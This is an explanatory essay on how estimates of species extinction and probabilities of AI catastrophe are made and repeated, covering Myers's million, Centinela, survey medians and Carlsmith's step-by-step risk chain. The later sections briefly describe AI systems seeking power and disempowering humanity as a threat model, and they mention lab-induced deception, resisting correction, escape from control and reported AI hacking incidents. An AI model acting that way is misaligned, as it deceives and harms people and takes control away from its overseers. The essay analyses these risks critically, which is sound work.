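Evidence from other invertebrates is mixed. *This is the way the world ends*, a study of Australian invertebrates, describes 200 species found only on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean. Nobody has reported 49 of them for at least a century, yet none of these is officially extinct. The 49 include a flea and a tick that lived only on a rat species that died out in about 1902. But none of the 218 butterfly species found only in Australia, which specialists know well, is known to have gone extinct.

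### The million threatened species

In 2019, another million made headlines. IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, estimated that one million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction. Andy Purvis, a biologist at the Natural History Museum in London who worked on the estimate, explained it in a post for IPBES (Purvis, in *A million threatened species?*). The sum is short:

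10 percent of 5.5 million insect species = 550,000

25 percent of 2.6 million other species = 650,000

Total = 1.2 million

Purvis gives the second product as 625,000, but the error doesn't matter because he rounds the total to a million, saying the inputs are too imprecise for anything finer. The 25 percent is an average across groups that the IUCN has assessed. The 10 percent for insects is less certain, since it comes mainly from data on dragonflies worldwide and on bees, butterflies and some beetles in Europe. Halving the insect percentage would still leave a total of 925,000.

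Unlike the million in *The Sinking Ark*, this million has a published derivation. It also estimates something different, the number of species that are threatened but still alive. Purvis puts the risk of extinction for the least endangered of them at 10 percent or more over 100 years. If all million species faced a 10 percent risk, about 100,000 would die out in a century, or 1,000 a year. The true figure would be higher if nothing changed, because many threatened species are in greater danger, but conservation could save some of them.

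### The plants of Centinela

Centinela is a ridge of only 40 square kilometres in western Ecuador, one of the three regions on which Myers based his later calculations. In 1991 the botanists Calaway Dodson and Alwyn Gentry reported that farmers had felled the last of its forest and that 90 plant species found nowhere else were probably extinct. Wilson named this kind of loss "Centinelan extinction", and the ridge became the standard example of how clearing one small forest could destroy dozens of species almost instantly.

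White, Pitman and colleagues (2024) checked this claim in *Refuting the hypothesis of Centinelan extinction at its place of origin*. Dodson and Gentry had never published a full list of the 90 species, so White and colleagues used an unpublished checklist the two botanists had typed in 1983. From its 1,103 entries they reconstructed a list of 98 supposed endemics, meaning species that live in only one place. They then searched plant collections, databases and the surrounding forests. All the species except one tiny orchid had turned up elsewhere.

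In November 2021 the team searched a nearby forest for four species that botanists still knew only from Centinela, and found two within an hour. One was a herb that earlier botanists had named *Gasteranthus extinctus* because they believed it was extinct. By 1991 collectors had gathered nearly all the supposed endemics at other sites, but nobody had put the scattered records together.

Some of the forest had also survived. White and colleagues identified at least 19 fragments of 8 to 144 hectares, along with thousands of mature trees in pastures and ravines. Reports of total destruction had kept plant collectors away for 25 years, so the reports went uncorrected.

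Another 42 plants on the old checklist remain unidentified, though White and colleagues expect them to turn up elsewhere too. Many of the surviving species have only a few individuals left in scattered patches and will die out without help. Dodson and Gentry had offered their claim as a hypothesis, and it was mostly later writers who treated it as an established case.

Centinela complicates the argument that current estimates must be too low because of unseen species. Pimm and colleagues reasoned that undescribed species mostly have small ranges and so are at high risk. White and colleagues found that a species may appear to have a small range only because few people have looked for it. Both effects are real, and no one knows how far they cancel out.

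### Are extinctions slowing down?

Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who lost the bet with Simon, argued in 2023 that whole genera of land vertebrates were disappearing at a rapidly accelerating rate, as part of a sixth mass extinction. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, tested this across all the groups the IUCN has assessed. They found that 102 genera had died out since 1500, less than half a percent of the 22,760 assessed. Three-quarters of the extinct genera had lived only on islands. Extinctions were most frequent in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and the rate has fallen since.

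In October 2025 Saban and Wiens published a second analysis, covering 912 extinct species. The University of Arizona announced the result under the headline *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, which is stronger than the statistics support. According to the passage reprinted by the blog Climate Science (2026), which doubts that there is an extinction crisis, the decline in extinction rates was statistically significant in arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) and plants, but not in birds, mammals or all species combined. The results are good evidence that recorded extinctions have not recently accelerated, but rather weak evidence that extinctions have slowed in general.

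Purvis had already rejected the idea of a slowdown in his post for IPBES. Specialists often confirm an extinction only decades after it happens, so the counts for the latest decades are always too low. Conservationists also prevented 16 bird extinctions between 1994 and 2004, when only 10 were recorded or probable. Wiens and Saban tried to allow for late reporting by adding 37 genera that the IUCN lists as possibly extinct. This raised the totals for some decades from the 1960s onward but did not move the peak.

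Invasive species on islands caused most of the recorded extinctions, but most living species are on continents, where the main threat is habitat loss. Saban and Wiens, quoted in the Arizona Daily Star (2025), wrote that past extinctions "should not necessarily be seen as a preview" of future ones. This also weakens the optimists' case. If cleared forests have left a large extinction debt, heavy losses could still follow a century with few recorded extinctions.

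Ceballos and Ehrlich defended their thesis, telling CNN that the species lost in the past century would normally have taken thousands of years to disappear. That may be true, but it concerns the speed of loss. *A sixth mass extinction?* in Science News explains that a mass extinction means the loss of at least 75 percent of species, which would take nearly 14,000 years at a constant 100 E/MSY. The claim that a mass extinction has begun is therefore mostly a forecast that the rate will rise or stay high for a very long time.

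Cowie's reply in *Trends in Ecology and Evolution*, which The Spectator (2025) quoted, was partly political. He wrote that playing down the sixth mass extinction "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen". Whether or not he is right, that has no bearing on the extinction rate. The title of Wiens and Saban's (2025) paper, *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*, was no more conciliatory. The disagreement is narrower than the tone suggests, since Wiens also believes that the Earth is close to a major and "catastrophic" loss of diversity, according to the magazine's earlier article *Is the ‘sixth mass extinction’ a myth?* (2025).

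### What happened to Myers's million?

The table applies the main estimates to a world of eight million species over the 25 years of Myers's forecast. Simon and Myers gave numbers of species, and the others gave rates. The estimates also cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

| Estimate | E/MSY | Extinctions per year | Extinctions in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1984 | 6 | 50 | 1,250 |
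| Heywood and Stuart, 1992 | 77 | 600 | 15,000 |
| Pimm and colleagues, 2014 | 100 | 800 | 20,000 |
| Lomborg, 2001 | 140 | 1,100 | 28,000 |
| Cowie and colleagues, 2022 | 150–260 | 1,200–2,100 | 30,000–52,000 |
| Wilson's preferred rate | 1,000 | 8,000 | 200,000 |
| Myers, 1979 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |

The million species that Myers forecast would die out by 2000 almost certainly did not. By Pimm and colleagues' measure, his forecast was about 50 times too high, while Simon's 50 species a year was about 16 times too low. Myers would have been right only if species in general had died out at 20 times the highest rate in any of the bird, mammal and amphibian groups that Pimm and colleagues examined.

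Purvis defends some of the early forecasts by arguing that they referred to species committed to extinction. IPBES estimates that about half a million land species are now committed to extinction. The defence doesn't fit the passage in *The Sinking Ark* well, because Myers wrote there of the "elimination" of a million species. Even if he meant species committed to extinction, the IPBES figure is about half of his, and IPBES published it 19 years after his deadline.

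There is a small chance that he was closer than this. Most tropical insects had no names in 1975, so biologists have no list to check against the survivors. If hundreds of thousands of species with tiny ranges disappeared along with the forests, there would be no record of it. A complete list of the survivors won't exist soon either. May calculated that at the current pace of about 15,000 new species a year, taxonomists would need 480 years to describe them all, though he hoped that genetic methods would cut this to about a century.

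## Are probabilities of AI catastrophe made and spread in the same way?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community long interested in AI, and became widely known in 2023, according to *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of the idea.

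In September 2026 the numbers reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, backed him in a reply. He wrote of the chance that AI will kill all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the reply in full.

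People who quote such figures often mix up different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists an estimate of 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly after a survey figure for extinction. But Amodei was estimating the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. Such a catastrophe could leave billions of people alive. The overview does acknowledge that definitions of doom vary and that many experts give no time span.

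### Where the figures come from

Some figures are personal judgements. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Nobody can check the steps, because he has not published any. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50 percent instead. Both figures come from Hinton, who has said that his own impression is above 50 percent and that he arrives at the lower range after allowing for the views of colleagues who worry less.

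Surveys collect many such judgements. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported 2,778 responses, 15 percent of the working addresses. Each person saw only some of the questions. Three versions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

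| Probability that | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. People who quote the survey often choose the mean of 14.4 percent, as the Cosmos Institute's essay does, but at least half of those who answered that question said 5 percent or less.

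The last row of the table should also make readers cautious. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause the outcome in the first row, so it cannot be more likely than that outcome, yet its median was twice as high. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different respondents to the two questions, so the wording probably caused the difference. The survey's date estimates had the same problem. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

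*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first question to the audience of a Harvard event about AI risk. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. Because they had chosen to attend, their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers now think.

It is also possible to break the catastrophe into steps and multiply. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

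| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically, at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% |
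| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 percent

Carlsmith's method resembles the chain of shares Meadows used to defend Myers's million, but Carlsmith published his chain himself, so readers could dispute each step. Small changes to the steps have a large effect on the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent. The calculation behind the IPBES million is much less fragile because biologists assessed thousands of species to get its percentages, whereas Carlsmith's are all judgements.

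In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting contest, Bates tried to allow for this uncertainty by giving each step a range of probabilities. The best estimate was about 1.6 percent. Bates warned against relying on that number too, because averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

### Do half of AI researchers expect a 10 percent risk?

The best-known claim about these probabilities comes from an earlier AI Impacts survey, in 2022. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Harari and two technology campaigners opened a *New York Times* essay with it (Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*). They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10 percent chance that it will crash and kill everyone. They then wrote that over 700 top academics and researchers behind the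 leading AI companies had been asked in the survey, and that half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment.

Just over 700 people answered some part of the survey, but only 162 answered the question with a median of 10 percent, so the "half" was about 81 people. That question was about "human inability to control" AI, a phrase Harari and colleagues left out, which made the question sound like the broader one about AI advances in general. The median answer to the broader question, which 149 people answered, was 5 percent.

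They may also have had another result in mind. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". This question had 559 answers, which makes it a much better basis for the claim, but respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The essay also doesn't mention that another 25 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

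The plane analogy left out more of the survey's details. It compared the respondents to the engineers who built a plane, but they were researchers who had published papers at two AI conferences, and many had no part in building the leading models. It also replaced "extinction or disempowerment" with a crash that kills everyone on board.

Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, called the claim false. It was careless as a description of the 2022 survey, but the 2023 survey partly supported it. Of the 661 people who answered the question about control, 51.4 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent. On the other versions of the question the share was lower, down to 41.2 percent. So the claim is roughly right for one wording and somewhat too high for the others. The repeated figure of 40,000 species a year never received similar support.

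It is harder to tell whether the respondents represent their field. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have dropped out on seeing the extinction questions, but Mitchell was talking about people who never started. Grace and colleagues also looked for bias in who responded and found none large enough to change the results much.

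Qualifications disappear from personal estimates even faster. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, but he gave the 10 percent as his own view. In a PBS interview carried by TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar reported him as saying "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance", which turned his personal estimate into something close to a company's position.

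This doesn't always happen. The treaty proposal that quoted Amodei also cites the 2023 survey. It states that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and it keeps the condition that AI must first outperform humans at all tasks.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Late in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) summarized the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent. The experts disagreed even more among themselves,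 with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.25 to 12 percent. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for persuading others.

The institute also found that the public's answers depend on how a survey asks for them. Grace and colleagues reported that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold between formats. The graduates gave far lower numbers after seeing the odds of some rare events. By comparison, Simon's 50 extinctions a year and Myers's 40,000 differ by a factor of 800. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown by how much.

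In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. That July, AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance by then, and the experts 8.6 percent. The result weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended to anyone who put any trust in the numbers. But it doesn't show that the experts' estimate is correct, since someone can be right about how quickly AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people.

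### Is any number better than none?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. Forecasters can normally justify a probability from past cases or from a reliable theory. Insurers, for example, have records of car accidents. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end civilization, but they can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, and no theory connects what researchers can measure to that outcome.

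*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) includes a comparison that treats advanced AI as similar to an intelligent species. The resulting estimates run from less than one in ten billion to 50 percent, and the combined figure depends mainly on how the analyst chooses to average them. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99 percent, but their weighted geometric mean is 0.0141 percent, over 400 times lower.

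A forecaster's record on other questions may not help much in judging their forecasts of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a number below 1 percent. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with probabilities across the whole range, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from a standard score who was better. The example is rather extreme. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1 percent chance, about a thousand would be enough, but nobody has a thousand questions that resemble human extinction.

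Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how the numbers affect officials. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's figure were about a thousand times lower. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, made a similar complaint about Hubinger, arguing that most people who hear "10%" from a senior scientist assume it is an expert estimate, but no field has a record of predicting such an event.

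One reply is that a decision needs some estimate of the probability. A government that spends nothing on a danger is treating its probability as negligible, even if no official has written down a number. The Cosmos Institute's essay answers that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They fund several approaches, prefer cheap and reversible measures, and watch for agreed warning signs. This is sensible and shows that a precise figure is unnecessary. But people already accept that the risk of a pandemic is substantial, because pandemics have happened many times. Whether the risk from AI is substantial is disputed, and anyone deciding how much to spend on it has to take at least a rough view.

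In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman (2024) of the forecasting site Metaculus adds that stated probabilities let others see who has been right. This argument works well for forecasts of AI progress, as the 2025 check showed, but much less well for forecasts of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, whereas Myers wanted it on the sceptics. They favour policies that help even if the risk is tiny, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A reader commented under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. This is a good objection. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the numbers is convincing, but it doesn't support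 a low estimate.

### How far does the comparison with Myers go?

Several writers have compared AI warnings with earlier environmental ones, though not with Myers's. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) likens Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, to Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in the 1970s. It asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. Bailey's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023) comes closer to Myers's subject. It cites a 1970 forecast by S. Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, that 75 percent of animal species would be extinct before 2000.

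Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes the process in most detail. Intellectuals first show that something could destroy civilization in an extreme case. Some of them then describe how it might happen soon, stating their assumptions, and activists and journalists repeat the story without the assumptions. One of Palladium's examples is *AI 2027*, a scenario whose title many readers took as a prediction. *AI 2027* explained in a footnote, later moved to the foreword, that 2027 was only its writers' most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were 2028 to 2032. People who repeated Myers's estimate dropped his "let us suppose" in much the same way, although it was in the main text.

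These comparisons help explain how warnings spread, but failed alarms do not refute a new one. Past predictions of human extinction must all have failed, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Palladium accepts that each case needs judging on its merits. In one of its own examples, British politicians in the 1930s feared that bombing would destroy civilization. They were half right, since bombers did destroy cities, though civilization survived.

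The numbers also differ in how easily they can be proved wrong. Myers gave a count, and the error in a count can be measured. If a million species had died out by 2000, biologists would probably have found far more losses among the groups they know well. A probability for a single event is much harder to disprove. Bailey's examples of failed prophecies include a remark by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. Russell therefore gave survival a 25 percent chance. His estimate may have been too pessimistic, but humanity's survival does not disprove it in the way that events disproved Ripley's forecast.

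Simon's rule of projecting the past doesn't help here. AI has never wiped out humanity, so the rule gives a probability of zero, as it would for any one-time catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers projecting from deaths that AI has already caused. The estimated risk would probably be very low, but it would apply only to current technology, and the worry is about future systems. Simon's forecast for species likewise assumed that the future would resemble the past.

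Statisticians can avoid the zero with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in n years, the rule gives it a chance of m ÷ (n + m + 1) of happening in the next m. For the next ten years, the result depends on when the count begins:

From 1956, when AI research got its name: 10 ÷ (70 + 10 + 1) ≈ 12 percent

From the origin of our species, about 300,000 years ago: 10 ÷ (300,000 + 10 + 1) ≈ 0.003 percent

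The first answer is close to Hubinger's only by coincidence. Both come from the same lack of evidence, and nothing in the record shows which starting point is right.

The AI forecasters have behaved better than Myers and his admirers in two respects. Many label their numbers as opinion, as Hubinger did. They also disagree in public, with estimates ranging from the investor Marc Andreessen's zero to Yudkowsky's 95 percent or more, so anyone who looks up the subject can see that no figure is settled. Myers wrote in the late 1980s that the leading forecasts agreed, which made them seem better founded than they were.

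AI systems also exist now, so researchers can test how they behave. The Cosmos Institute's essay acknowledges that researchers can make current models behave deceptively in the laboratory, and that training a model on a specific task can make it misbehave more broadly. There have been failures outside the laboratory too. In the PBS interview carried by TPT, Ramkumar said that Coxon's resignation came on top of several incidents of AI systems hacking other companies.

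Such incidents are evidence that current safeguards can fail, but they can't be converted into a probability of extinction. Myers faced a similar gap in 1979 between the area of forest cleared and the number of species lost. Ecologists later narrowed it by comparing their predictions with actual losses. AI researchers can do the same for smaller failures by predicting when models will deceive their users or resist correction, and then checking. But they can't test predictions about the last step, from a system that escapes control to the death of everyone, because they would have to observe the catastrophe itself.
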